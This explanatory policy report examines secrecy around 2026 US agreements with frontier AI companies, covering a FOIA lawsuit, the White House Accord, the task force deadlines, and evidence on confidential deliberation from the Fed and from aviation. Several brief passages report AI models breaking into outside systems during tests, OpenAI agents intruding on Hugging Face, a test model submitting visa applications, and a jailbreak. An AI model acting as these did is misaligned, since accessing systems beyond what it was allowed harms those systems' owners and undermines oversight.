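The government cited Exemption 1, which covers classified information, and argued that releasing the records could cause "grave damage to national security". This seems to conflict with the official's remark in August, which implied that the framework was not classified. Some passages may be classified, the text may have been classified later, or the official may have been speaking imprecisely. If the text was already classified on August 4, the company staff at the briefing would normally have needed security clearances to see it.

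The government based its Exemption 3 claim on the secrecy provisions of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Congress passed that act so that companies could tell the government about hacking threats without the details becoming public. The act does not obviously protect a framework that officials wrote, unless the text includes information that companies supplied.

The government's case for Exemption 4, which covers confidential business information, is easier to follow. The 28 messages name the trusted partners that officials cleared to use a model before its release. The government took those names from customer lists that AI companies had submitted in confidence, and customer lists are a common example of a trade secret.

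The government relied on three protections under Exemption 5, which cover presidential communications, internal deliberations, and legal advice. The protection for deliberations normally covers drafts and recommendations until an agency adopts a policy. An official had declared the framework complete by the August deadline, so that protection would be a weak ground for withholding the final text. The protection for presidential communications is broader and can also cover final documents.

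In the index, the earliest message to an AI company about trusted partners is dated June 25, five weeks before the date on the framework. The last is dated September 17, more than two weeks after Protect Democracy sued. Officials were therefore deciding who could use unreleased models while they were still writing the rules for those decisions, and they continued during the lawsuit. The index does not identify the models or companies involved.

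The only record the government identified about legal authority was the draft order of May 24, which includes a discussion between the cyber director's office and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, the unit that advises the executive branch on what the law allows. The index lists no finished legal opinion. It also lists nothing described as terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, so either those terms do not exist in writing or the search missed them.

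Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions by November 6, and until a judge rules, the reasons in the index are only the government's claims.

### The Accord of September 29

While the lawsuit was under way, the administration reached an agreement with AI companies that it chose to publicize. Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. The name uses Trump's preferred term for AI, which he ordered federal agencies to adopt the same day. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI. Reports from December instead give Musk's signatory company as SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which both made the White House commitments of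 July 2023, did not sign, although Microsoft had attended the August briefing.

Trump published the document, two pages including the signatures, on his social network, Truth Social. It contains four commitments for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. This includes risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons. The company should also make sure that its models don't break into computer systems.
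2. **An internal checking team.** A separate team tests whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. **An external auditor.** An independent auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the company's teams and from the auditors, and make sure that the company deals with the problems.

The obvious background to the promise about breaking into systems is that, in the months before the signing, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed cases in which their models got into outside systems during tests.

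The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. They accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but committed to them without waiting for legislation. Trump called the Accord morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. At the signing event, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

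The Accord goes further on outside checks than the 2023 White House commitments, which did not name anyone to carry out such checks. The companies have now promised to bring in an auditor, but each company picks its own, and the auditor reports to a committee of that company's board. None of the four commitments requires a company to show the findings to the government or the public. The Accord also does not define what makes an auditor independent, so it is unclear whether an accounting firm that earns large fees from the same company would qualify.

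The government has a much larger role in the unpublished framework, under which it can test a model itself before release. Of the two agreements, the public can read only the Accord, under which companies check themselves.

### The task force and its December deadlines

On October 4 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, would head it. Clayton is the chair, and Ferguson and two other officials, Scott Kupor and Emil Michael, are vice chairs.

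The task force first acted in response to an incident at Anthropic. A State Department spokesman said that a model the company was testing had submitted visa applications (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The four leaders then warned all AI companies that they would not tolerate late reports of such incidents or failure to fix them. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that Michael would build a system for companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and similar problems.

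The group adopted its charter at its first official meeting on October 15. This started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for it to decide how the government should deal with AI. The group commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers. According to the White House, members did not discuss new laws or rules. Clayton and Cairncross will run a working group on the Accord, so Cairncross will help oversee the published agreement while his office defends the secrecy of the unpublished one.

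As signed, the Accord had no dates. On December 3 the task force's leaders met representatives of the six companies and agreed some. Semafor reported the deadlines first, citing an administration official, and judged that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement", in a passage quoted by Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). That evening the White House posted the commitments on X. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, set them out:

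| Part of the Accord | What each company agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | December 31, 2026 |
| Internal controls | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | January 31, 2027 |
| Internal checking team | Form the team | December 31, 2026 |
| External auditor | Hire the auditor | December 31, 2026 |
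| Board committee | Aim to hold a meeting to review compliance | January 31, 2027 |

These deadlines are for starting work, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The promises also remain voluntary, as Stan pointed out, and companies only "aim" to hold the board meeting. The order of the dates is awkward too, because a company must hire its auditor a month before it needs to have the minimum standards that the auditor would presumably check. Each company writes its own standards, so passing an audit could mean something different at Meta than at Anthropic.

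The roadmap is the only item that the companies promised to announce. Outsiders will learn whether a company has hired its auditor, or whether its board committee has met, only if the company or an official chooses to tell them.

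## Three views of how open the talks should be

The Trump administration has said little about why it published the Accord but not the framework. Officials, companies and their critics hold roughly three views on how open the talks behind such documents should be. Some would keep the talks private, some would open them, and some would open the process but keep only the dangerous details secret. Hardly anyone has written out a complete argument for any of these views, so readers have to piece them together from letters, court papers and remarks to reporters.

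### Keep the talks private

The industry's view appears most clearly in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The paper distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting, which people often confuse. Information sharing is voluntary and continual, and it happens before anything has gone wrong. For example, a company might tell an agency about a new ability it has noticed in a model or about early red-teaming results. Incident reporting follows a defined event, usually because a law or order requires it. The Forum wants governments to keep the two separate. It argued that if volunteering a warning also triggers a duty to file a formal report, companies "will rationally limit what they share".

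Together with what officials have said, the argument runs like this:

1. Officials need facts that only the companies have, such as what a model did in tests before its release.
2. Under a voluntary scheme, the companies decide how much to tell.
3. Companies tell less when the news could hurt them. According to the Forum, the value of sharing "erodes quickly if participants fear that sharing will expose them" to penalties, lawsuits or a loss of ground to rivals.
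4. People compromise more easily when nobody outside the room can hold them to their first offer. Senator Schumer wanted the guests at his closed forums to be "trying to come to some consensus and some solutions", as VentureBeat quoted him.
5. Companies release new models every few months, and laws take much longer. Officials wrote the 2026 framework in 60 days.
6. Therefore officials should talk to companies in private and decide afterwards what to publish, if anything.

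Officials act as if the third premise were true. GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws that the White House launched in July 2026, relies on the 2015 law that protects companies from liability when they share information about hacking threats. That protection was due to expire on September 30. At the launch, a senior official said that without renewal "this effort is fundamentally challenged" (quoted in Protect Democracy's *Complaint*, 2026). The government also gave a version of the premise in October, when it cited the companies' confidential customer lists as a reason not to name the trusted partners, as Bot Mutiny reported.

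The companies' fear of investors is also understandable, since two leading AI companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public in September, and bad news about a model could lower the price. But a company selling shares to the American public generally has to disclose serious risks to buyers, so it could not lawfully withhold the worst news from them even if its talks with officials were private. Protect Democracy cited the same planned sales as a reason for openness, because so many people's money would depend on the government's decisions.

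The argument is weaker in its conclusion, which covers far more than its premises do. The Forum was writing about safety information. It did not argue for hiding who attended a meeting or the text of an agreement, and its own practice suggests that neither needs to be hidden. In March 2025 its members agreed to warn one another about flaws, threats and worrying capabilities. The warnings stay among the six companies, but the Forum has published the three categories of information that the agreement covers and the nine purposes for which a recipient may use it.

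The fifth premise supports informality, but an informal agreement can still be public. Officials who finished a framework on day 60 could have published it the next day.

Secrecy also does nothing to ease the fear of a regulatory penalty, which the Forum lists, because the official who hears the bad news may be able to impose one. In June the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with the order that took two of its models offline. Officials later said the reason was a narrow "jailbreak", a way of getting a model past its safeguards. A company that remembers June might keep quiet about a jailbreak even in a private meeting. To reassure it, officials would need to promise not to use volunteered information against it, and they could make that promise in public.

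The fourth premise supports privacy better, at least while talks are under way. Negotiators who expect reporters to quote their opening offers will make more cautious ones. The case for privacy is less clear after the talks end, although a company may be guarded during them if it expects publication a year later.

### Open the talks

Some critics want the talks held in public. In June 2023 the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which assesses governments' AI policies, objected to the Senate's private AI briefings. "The work of the Congress should be conducted in the open," it wrote in a letter to Schumer, which VentureBeat quoted. Senator Elizabeth Warren told the Washington Examiner that if technology billionaires wanted rules to protect their "near-monopolies", they could lobby for those rules in public.

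The demands of 2026 mostly concern the framework. Twenty-eight organisations wrote to Trump on September 9 asking him to release it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules on AI, led the effort with the Center for Democracy and Technology. The signatories also wrote that the government should develop the framework "in a transparent manner", but they did not ask for meeting minutes or the positions each company took.

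Their case, with steps from others who share it, is as follows:

1. The largest AI companies gain from rules that suit their own products and burden their competitors.
2. When only those companies see a draft, nobody in the room speaks for smaller developers, customers or the public.
3. The rules will therefore lean towards the companies that saw them, even if nobody intends it. The coalition warned that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could "enable regulatory capture".
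4. Outsiders cannot correct rules that they cannot see. "Courts cannot review action they cannot identify," as Protect Democracy put it in its complaint, and Congress cannot properly oversee a programme whose terms it has not read.
5. The main pressure on a company to keep a voluntary commitment is its reputation. Customers and voters cannot hold a company to a promise they have never read. Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote on X: "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work", a post quoted by Nolan.
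6. Therefore governments should let outsiders take part, or at the very least publish the text, the participants and the legal authority.

Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a critic of the large technology companies, added that publishing the text would not be enough. The government's evaluations are also secret, so the public "can't scrutinize the quality or the relevance of the benchmarks". Her position goes further than Protect Democracy's, whose complaint expressly excludes the classified benchmarks and thresholds.

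Protect Democracy also argued that secrecy makes AI less safe. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, OpenAI published a 37-page account on August 26. Two independent organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own analysis the same day, based on about 1,300 transcripts. Other developers can learn from these reports, but they cannot find out whether the government's review tests for the same kind of failure. The example is also weak evidence against the claim that companies only admit bad news in private. OpenAI could hardly have hidden an attack on another company, and candour matters most when nobody outside yet knows that something has gone wrong.

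The fifth premise is in tension with another complaint that the same critics make. Protect Democracy called the framework a regulatory regime in all but name, and Adam Thierer of the center-right R Street Institute called it a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". If that is right, companies comply because the government can keep their products off the market, and reputation has little to do with it. If the framework is truly voluntary, reputation may be their only reason to comply. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, objected to both the secrecy and the voluntariness when he wrote of "secret, voluntary rules" in an X post that Forlini reported. The critics can reach their conclusion without settling whether the framework is voluntary, because people should be able to read a rule that the government enforces, and they also need to read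 a promise that only public opinion enforces.

### How secrecy could favour large companies

According to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026), the administration generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its conversations about the framework. *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (Stan, 2026) summarized the coalition's worry as everyone else working "blind". The critics have described several ways this could help the largest companies.

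A company that comments on a draft, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did, can ask for a definition that its products already meet or point out that a clause would delay its next release, while a competitor who never sees the draft cannot object.

A developer that knows how the government will judge a model can prepare by designing its tests and security to match. Protect Democracy argued that companies outside the scheme cannot know why officials excluded them or what they are missing.

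Customers may treat a completed government review as a mark of quality. The framework reportedly covers only closed models. Nolan found that companies working with open-weight models (which anyone can download) were unsure whether they could submit theirs, and some feared that customers would switch to "government-approved" closed models.

The trusted partners can use a model before their competitors. Protect Democracy complained that independent and open-source software developers seem to have no way to become partners, and that competitors don't know what the partners know.

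Secrecy causes the first two problems, and publication would at least reduce them. The other two come from the design of the scheme. If the White House published the framework, closed models would still be the only ones with a government review, and the trusted partners would still have their head start. Publication would help people debate both problems, but fixing them would also require different rules.

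Being left out can also help a company, because the burden of review falls on the leaders. Nolan reported the view that firms trying to catch up would face fewer regulatory obstacles if the framework did not cover their models. Whether being left out helps a company more than it hurts depends partly on how much customers care about the review, and the scheme is probably too new for anyone to know.

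Supporters of a voluntary scheme can share this worry about incumbents. Kristian Stout, director of innovation policy at the International Center for Law & Economics, praised Trump's June order for rejecting mandatory licensing in the centre's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026). He also warned that classified benchmarks and federal decisions could turn the voluntary review into a gatekeeping system that favours established companies.

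### Allies who disagree about regulation

The coalition includes groups that rarely sign the same letter, such as Public Citizen and the Consumer Federation of America, which usually want stricter rules for business, and Americans for Prosperity, which usually wants fewer rules. The R Street Institute is also a member.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that signed the coalition's letter, wants Congress to hold hearings and write its own framework for frontier AI. In its own commentary, it described the administration's steps as giving the executive branch "unprecedented and dangerous" authority. R Street also distrusts executive power but has very different hopes for Congress. In the same month as the letter, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. Thierer and a colleague attacked the bill as a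 plan for comprehensive government control in the R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar "Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act" is AI Authoritarianism* (2026). Thierer had already told Fortune that the administration's framework looked set to be "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than anything under Biden.

The allies who want more regulation presumably suspect that the hidden text asks too little of the companies, while those who want less suspect that it gives officials too much power. The seven pages could disappoint both groups, for example if they set weak tests but still let officials delay any model. The alliance would probably break up soon after publication, since its members would then have to discuss what the rules should say.

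The critics also disagree about whether companies are steering the government, as in the usual account of regulatory capture, or the government is steering companies. In June, Thierer worried about government pressure on companies. He said in the R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026) that the administration's priorities seemed to have shifted to "taking down Anthropic". He did not want officials to use their discretion against companies that were out of political favour. Protect Democracy likewise accused the administration of having retaliated against AI companies. An article in Just Security, an online journal of law and national security, raised both concerns. It argued that, on a broad reading of the June order, the White House and a small set of developers could together "restructure and control the market".

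One of the three companies that commented on the framework had lost the use of its two best models to a government order a few weeks earlier. Favouritism explains this better than the simple version of the capture story does, because an official with unpublished criteria can reward one large company and punish another. In either case, critics propose that the government publish the criteria so that others can see whether officials treated like cases alike.

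### Open the process and close the dangerous details

In *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* (2026), Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute argues that people want someone independent to check a laboratory's claims so that they can rely on the model without testing it themselves. He accepts that officials should not publish details that could help someone mount an AI-powered cyberattack, but says they could protect those details with "specific, targeted restrictions" without hiding everything else. He sees no reason to keep secret how the White House's framework defines a "covered model" or "state of the art", or the criteria that reviewers use.

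Five Democratic senators took a similar position on August 3, the day before the White House briefing. In a letter published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly asked the administration nine questions and requested a public answer within 30 days, "with a classified annex if necessary". As vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, Warner regularly deals with secrets, and he still thought officials could answer mostly in public.

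Combining the two gives this argument:

1. A government reviews models so that people who cannot test them can rely on them.
2. People can rely on a review only if they know who carries it out, by what criteria and under what legal authority.
3. Businesses also need to know the rules in order to plan. The senators wrote that even justified interventions can do harm when "standards and decision-making processes are opaque, ad hoc, or unpredictable".
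4. Some details would help attackers, and some would expose a company's trade secrets.
5. Officials can separate those details from the rest.
6. Therefore the government should publish the process, withhold only the details that would do harm, and show the withheld part to people who are cleared to see it.

The third premise gives companies their own reason to want openness. The senators warned that customers who cannot predict whether the US government will suspend an American model may choose a Chinese one. They pointed out that a Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the June order against Anthropic. This is weak evidence, because the shares might have risen for some other reason, but the general point is reasonable. A hospital choosing a model to build its software on would want to know what could make that model suddenly unavailable.

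The senators also asked about informal pressure. They wanted to know what legal authority officials are using when they ask a company to change a model and hint at export controls if it refuses. They also asked how officials record such requests under FOIA and the other federal records laws. No other demand in 2026 comes as close to the content of the private talks. Publishing the framework would not answer these questions, because an official can pressure a company in a phone call unrelated to the framework.

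Other legislators have supported parts of this view, including Senator Budd in his June letter about CAISI's findings. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of a bipartisan bill to put a civilian agency in charge, told Fortune that AI governance belongs where "it can be seen and questioned", outside the national security agencies.

This view and the coalition's differ little on the framework itself. The coalition accepted that there "may be legitimate reasons to withhold some portions", and Protect Democracy asked for the "unclassified procedural and contractual architecture". The two views differ more over the talks. A government could negotiate in complete secrecy, publish the finished rules with a few lines blacked out, and satisfy most of what Londoño asked for. Warren and the Center for AI and Digital Policy would still object, because the companies would already have had their say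 in private.

The administration rejected the fifth premise in October, when it refused to release any part of the 60 pages. Every paragraph of the seven-page framework may contain a secret, although officials explained the framework to a room of company staff. A second difficulty is that the officials who decide which details are dangerous are also the ones whom disclosure could embarrass. People who distrust the administration will not want to leave that choice to it, so under this view someone else, such as a judge or a congressional committee, would have to check its decisions.

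### The questions of fact

Part of the disagreement is about principle, and no study will settle it. The coalition wrote that public oversight of government "sits at the heart of our democratic system", and someone who believes that may want the text published even if secrecy produces slightly better safety information. Someone who thinks AI could cause a catastrophe may accept a good deal of secrecy to prevent one. But most of the premises are claims about how companies, officials and attackers behave, and evidence bears on them:

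1. **Do companies tell officials more in confidence?** The case for private talks depends mainly on this. If companies do speak more freely, it also matters whether the reason is that the public cannot hear or that the officials have promised not to punish them.
2. **Does private access change the rules?** The critics need to show that the companies in the room get something they would not have got in an open process. If they don't, the objection is only that the process is unfair.
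3. **How much would attackers learn?** The more of a framework or test report that would help an attacker, the less there is for the third view to publish.
4. **Do meeting registers work?** Other fields already require officials to record whom they meet. If people get round the rules by moving the conversation elsewhere, opening the talks may achieve less than its supporters hope.
5. **Can outsiders check promises made in private?** If they can do it from a company's published reports or a model's behaviour, a secret text does less damage than the critics fear.
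6. **Can officials release part of a record safely?** The third view fails if they cannot, and it also fails if companies stop talking as soon as they expect partial disclosure.

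## Whether confidentiality makes companies more candid

The case for private talks depends mainly on whether companies tell officials more when the public cannot hear. A small calculation shows when they would. Suppose a company has found a fault in one of its AI models. If it tells officials, it gains *g*, for instance help with the repair and some goodwill. If the news then becomes public, it loses *L*, through lost customers or a lower share price. The probability of that is *p*, so the expected loss is *pL*, and the company tells officials when *g* is greater than *pL*. With *g* = 2 and *L* = 10, it tells them only if *p* is below 0.2. (The numbers are invented, and only their proportions matter.)

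Confidentiality lowers *p*, so in this simple version it makes the company more candid. But officials can also punish the company for what it discloses. If they would respond by delaying its next release, at a cost of 3, the company loses more than it gains by disclosing, even if nothing leaks. A promise not to punish might solve this problem, but confidentiality cannot.

The company may also think the fault could become public even if it says nothing. If the probability of that is 0.45, and telling officials raises it to 0.6, then telling them adds 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 to the expected loss. The company gains 2 by telling them, so it does, even though the fault will then probably become public.

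So far the company can choose only between the truth and silence. In practice it can also understate, by describing a serious fault as a minor one. Officials may be just as grateful for the mild version, and nobody minds much if it leaks. The danger for the company is that somebody exposes the understatement, which might cost it 10. If officials publish what they hear, former employees, rivals and outside researchers can all compare the statement with what they know, so the probability of exposure might be 0.3. If only officials hear the statement and they have no way to check it, the probability might be 0.01. If they can test the model themselves, it might be 0.2. With a 0.05 probability that a private conversation leaks, the company's payoffs are:

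| Setting | Honest account | Understated account | Silence | Best choice for the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials publish what they hear | −8 | −1 | 0 | Silence |
| Private, and officials cannot check | 1.5 | 1.9 | 0 | Understatement |
| Private, and officials test the model | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | Honesty |

Secrecy gets the company to talk, but it also makes understatement easier, and in this example the company is honest only because officials can check what it says. Officials who hear more from companies in private therefore cannot assume that what they hear is accurate.

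### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

Nobody has compared what AI companies tell officials under different disclosure rules. The best evidence on whether people speak differently in private comes from an unexpected event at the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets interest rates at the US central bank, the Federal Reserve. The committee's 19 members are the seven governors in Washington and the 12 presidents of the regional Reserve Banks, and 12 of the 19 vote at any one time.

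Fed staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help write the minutes, and members believed that the tapes were then erased. They did not know that typed transcripts survived in an archive. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, the chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed that the transcripts existed. He opposed publishing them and, as LSE (2017) recounted, had told Congress that publication would make the meetings "nearly unproductive". The Fed nevertheless agreed to release the old transcripts after five years, and later extended the policy to all future meetings. Researchers can therefore compare what members said when they thought their words would stay private with what they said when they expected them to be published.

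Members held back in public even before the change. Votes were always public, and *The FOMC* (Meade, 2005) compared them with what members said in the meetings. In its corrected figures for 1989 to 1997, voting members spoke against Greenspan's proposed interest rate 11.8 percent of the time but formally dissented only 7.5 percent of the time. Meade cited a similar gap at the US Supreme Court in the late 1800s, where justices disagreed in 40 percent of private conference votes and 9 percent of published decisions.

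Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, tested whether the discovery of the transcripts also made members more cautious in discussion. They used records of what each member said from 1989 to 1997. After 1993, members were less likely to voice disagreement with Greenspan, even when the researchers accounted for the state of the economy and the Fed's inflation forecasts. As a check, Meade and Stasavage ran the same test on the formal votes, which the transcripts should not have affected, and found no change.

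Swank, Swank and Visser (2007), in *How committees of experts interact with the outside world*, used the same data to compare 32 meetings before 1993 with 32 after. Voting members disagreed aloud 48 times out of 325 before the change and 27 times out of 320 after it, a fall from about 15 to 8 percent. But formal dissents also fell, from 35 to 13. Those votes were already public, so publishing the transcripts cannot easily explain that drop, and members may have had less to argue about in the later years. Swank and colleagues doubted this because they counted more unexpected rate decisions after 1993, but the difference was only eight meetings against five.

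Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, found a benefit as well as a cost in the wording of the transcripts. They used software to count words, questions and figures and to sort the remarks by topic, and they looked separately at the two main parts of each meeting. In one, members reported on the economy from prepared notes. In the other, Greenspan proposed a policy and members responded. After 1993, members quoted many more figures in both parts. In the policy discussion, they spoke 30 percent more words but made 16 percent fewer statements and asked 29 percent fewer questions, so the debate became more like a series of prepared speeches.

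The economy and the style of central banking were changing at the same time, so Hansen and colleagues also compared members with one another. A newcomer has more reputation to win or lose than someone who has been in the Federal Reserve for decades, so publicity should affect newcomers more. The researchers compared members whose experience differed by 20 years:

- **More preparation.** In the economic discussion, the newcomers' use of figures rose relative to the veterans' by about half of the earlier average, and they raised a wider range of topics.
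- **More conformity.** In the policy discussion, newcomers made relatively fewer statements, by about a third of the earlier average, and asked relatively fewer questions, by about half. They also kept to a narrower set of topics and became slightly more likely to go along with Greenspan.

The evidence that newcomers deferred to Greenspan is the weakest. The result was not statistically significant when the researchers sorted the remarks into 70 topics instead of 40, or when they used Meade and Stasavage's record of who had disagreed.

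To weigh preparation against conformity, Hansen and colleagues measured whether topics that one member raised came up later in others' remarks. Newcomers became more influential by this measure, including on Greenspan, and the researchers concluded that the gain from preparation was probably larger than the loss from conformity. They did not claim that interest-rate decisions improved.

Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026), in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, tried to judge the quality of the advice, using 5,570 recommendations from 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008. They also found less disagreement with the chairman after 1993, but they estimated that members gave the right advice more often when they expected publication. Members who leaned towards high or low interest rates held back that tendency to look like experts. The advice was better in recessions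 and worse in booms, with an overall gain when both kinds of error count equally. The result depends heavily on the researchers' assumptions, because nobody can observe which recommendation was right, and they inferred it from a mathematical model of how members vote.

These findings apply only partly to talks with AI companies. Fed members were largely interpreting data that staff had given them all, although regional presidents also brought confidential information about local businesses. A company has facts that officials lack, and it risks money as well as its reputation for good judgement if it admits a fault. The fall in questions may matter more for AI than the fall in dissent, because officials often learn unwelcome facts by asking. Officials who expect the public to read the transcript might avoid questions that make them look ignorant. But a company that expected publication might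 check its figures more carefully before the meeting.

Fed policymakers changed how they spoke even though the public would not read their words for five years. A company would probably mind a five-year delay less than a central banker does, because by then it would have replaced the AI model in question several times.

### Why watching a committee can make it worse

Andrea Prat, one of the three researchers who studied the transcripts' wording, explained in a 2005 theory paper, *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, how openness can do harm. He distinguished between seeing what an expert does and seeing the results. Suppose an adviser's own evidence points to an unusual choice. If outsiders can see his choice before they know how things turned out, he may ignore his evidence and pick what a capable adviser would most likely pick. He looks competent, but his employer loses the benefit of what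 he knew. If outsiders see only the results, he has no such reason to ignore his evidence.

Prat's argument implies that a government does less harm by publishing an AI model's test results than by publishing what each person advised before anyone had the results. But Prat's adviser wants to appear clever, while a company may want to hide a fault that published test results would expose.

In *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, Fehrler and Hughes (2018) tested the effect of openness in a laboratory. Two players voted for blue or red on behalf of an observer, and blue won unless both voted for red. Some players knew the right colour for certain, while others had only a hint that was right more often than not. The players could talk before they voted. Each player's payoff depended on how likely the observer thought that player was to be well informed, so neither player gained directly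 from a correct decision.

The researchers compared three rules. Under secrecy, the observer saw only the joint decision. Under full transparency, the observer also saw the conversation and each vote. Under what they called mild transparency, the observer saw the votes but not the conversation.

In theory, players who talk in secret should tell each other honestly how good their information is, and then follow the better-informed one. When the observer is listening, nobody wants to admit to having only a hint. A player who changes his mind after the conversation also reveals that he had only a hint, because a well-informed player would never need to. So each player sticks to his own hint, even when he thinks it is wrong. If half of the players know the answer, and the hints are right 60 percent of the time, the formulas of Fehrler and Hughes imply that pairs choose wrongly 10 percent of the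 time under secrecy and 20 percent under full transparency. All the extra errors come when red is right, because choosing red takes both players' votes. When blue, the default, is right, pairs make fewer errors under full transparency than under secrecy.

Most of the predictions held up. Players made more wrong decisions under full transparency than under secrecy, although they were more truthful in front of the observer than the theory predicted. Publishing only the votes (mild transparency) led to about as many errors as publishing everything, even though in theory it should have been harmless because players could still talk honestly in private.

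This result suggests a risk in keeping the talks private but publishing each company's final position. It does not apply to publishing a list of attendees or the text of an agreement. It also does not show how a company behaves when it is at fault, because the only thing the players had to hide was how little they knew.

### Where the conversation goes

Greenspan had also predicted that members would settle matters one to one before the meeting if they knew outsiders would read the transcript. Swank and colleagues found some signs of this. After 1993, disagreements voiced by the governors, who work in the same buildings in Washington, fell from 17 to 5. Those voiced by the regional presidents, who were not part of the governors' earlier discussions, fell from 31 to 22. Calomiris (2020) noted that presidents cast 72 of the 76 formal dissents between 1994 and 2013, and attributed the governors'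 few dissents to negotiation outside the meeting.

The main account comes from Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, who wrote that Greenspan visited the governors before meetings to explain which way he was leaning. Meyer joined after the 1993 change, so he could not say from experience whether Greenspan had done this earlier. Hansen and colleagues' results became stronger when they left out the governors, so private talks in Washington can't explain everything that changed.

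The Government in the Sunshine Act of 1976 has had a similar effect on other federal agencies, according to people who work under it. The act covers agencies run by a board or commission, such as the Federal Communications Commission. They must normally announce their meetings a week ahead and let the public watch, with ten exemptions. A conversation counts as a meeting if it concerns the agency's business and includes enough members to take official action. On a five-member commission that needs three members to act, two commissioners can discuss a case over lunch, but if a third joins them, the conversation counts as a meeting.

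The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work, concluded in 1984 that the act had weakened joint discussion among commissioners. They relied more on one-to-one conversations, messages passed through staff, and written votes cast without meeting. A committee the Conference set up in the 1990s largely agreed, and suggested letting agencies try private discussions if they published a summary soon afterwards.

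This evidence is weaker than the evidence about the Fed because it comes largely from reports by commissioners and their staff, who would have found private discussion more convenient. Nobody had transcripts from before and after the act to compare. The act also governs conversations between commissioners, so the evidence shows little about what companies tell them. It does suggest that if a government opened its formal meetings with AI companies, some of the conversation would move to phone calls.

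The Bank of England tried to publish more while keeping discussion frank. Members of its rate-setting committee debate freely on the first day of a two-day meeting and read out prepared statements on the second. In 2014 Kevin Warsh, a former Fed governor, recommended that the bank publish transcripts of the second day only, after a delay of several years, and Hays reported that the bank accepted his recommendations. Hansen and colleagues thought this was sensible, because members have already done their thinking by the second day.

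### Confidential reporting in aviation

An AI company that reports a fault is more like a pilot who risks losing a licence by reporting their own mistake than a Fed member who was afraid of looking foolish. The United States has run a confidential reporting system for pilots since 1976.

On December 1, 1974, the crew of a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood an instruction and flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA's. After the crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, started a reporting programme in 1975. It soon accepted that pilots would be reluctant to report their mistakes to an agency that could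 suspend them, so it asked the space agency, NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to collect the reports instead.

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System works like this:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or member of the cabin crew sends NASA an account of something that went wrong or nearly did.
2. NASA analysts read it. If it describes a crime or an accident, they pass it to the authorities with the name attached. Those reports get no protection.
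3. For other reports, NASA returns the part of the form that identifies the sender, with a date stamp, and keeps no record of the name. It also removes details, such as the airline, that could identify the people involved.
4. The FAA may not use the report to take action against the sender. If it learns of the same violation in another way, it can still open a case, but it normally waives the fine or suspension if the sender reported within ten days. The violation must have been unintentional, and the sender must have had no other violation in the previous five years.
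5. NASA publishes many of the reports, without names, in a database that anyone can search. It also sends out safety alerts and a monthly newsletter.

People have sent more than two million reports to NASA's aviation safety reporting system, including about 100,000 a year recently. But the system has always protected reporters in some way, so the total does not show how many reports people would have sent without protection. The waiver of penalties also gives pilots a selfish reason to report, especially when they think a controller or an instrument has already recorded the mistake. A company that expects its fault to come out anyway is in the same position. NASA does not verify most reports, and because reporting is voluntary, the totals cannot show how often a given error happens.

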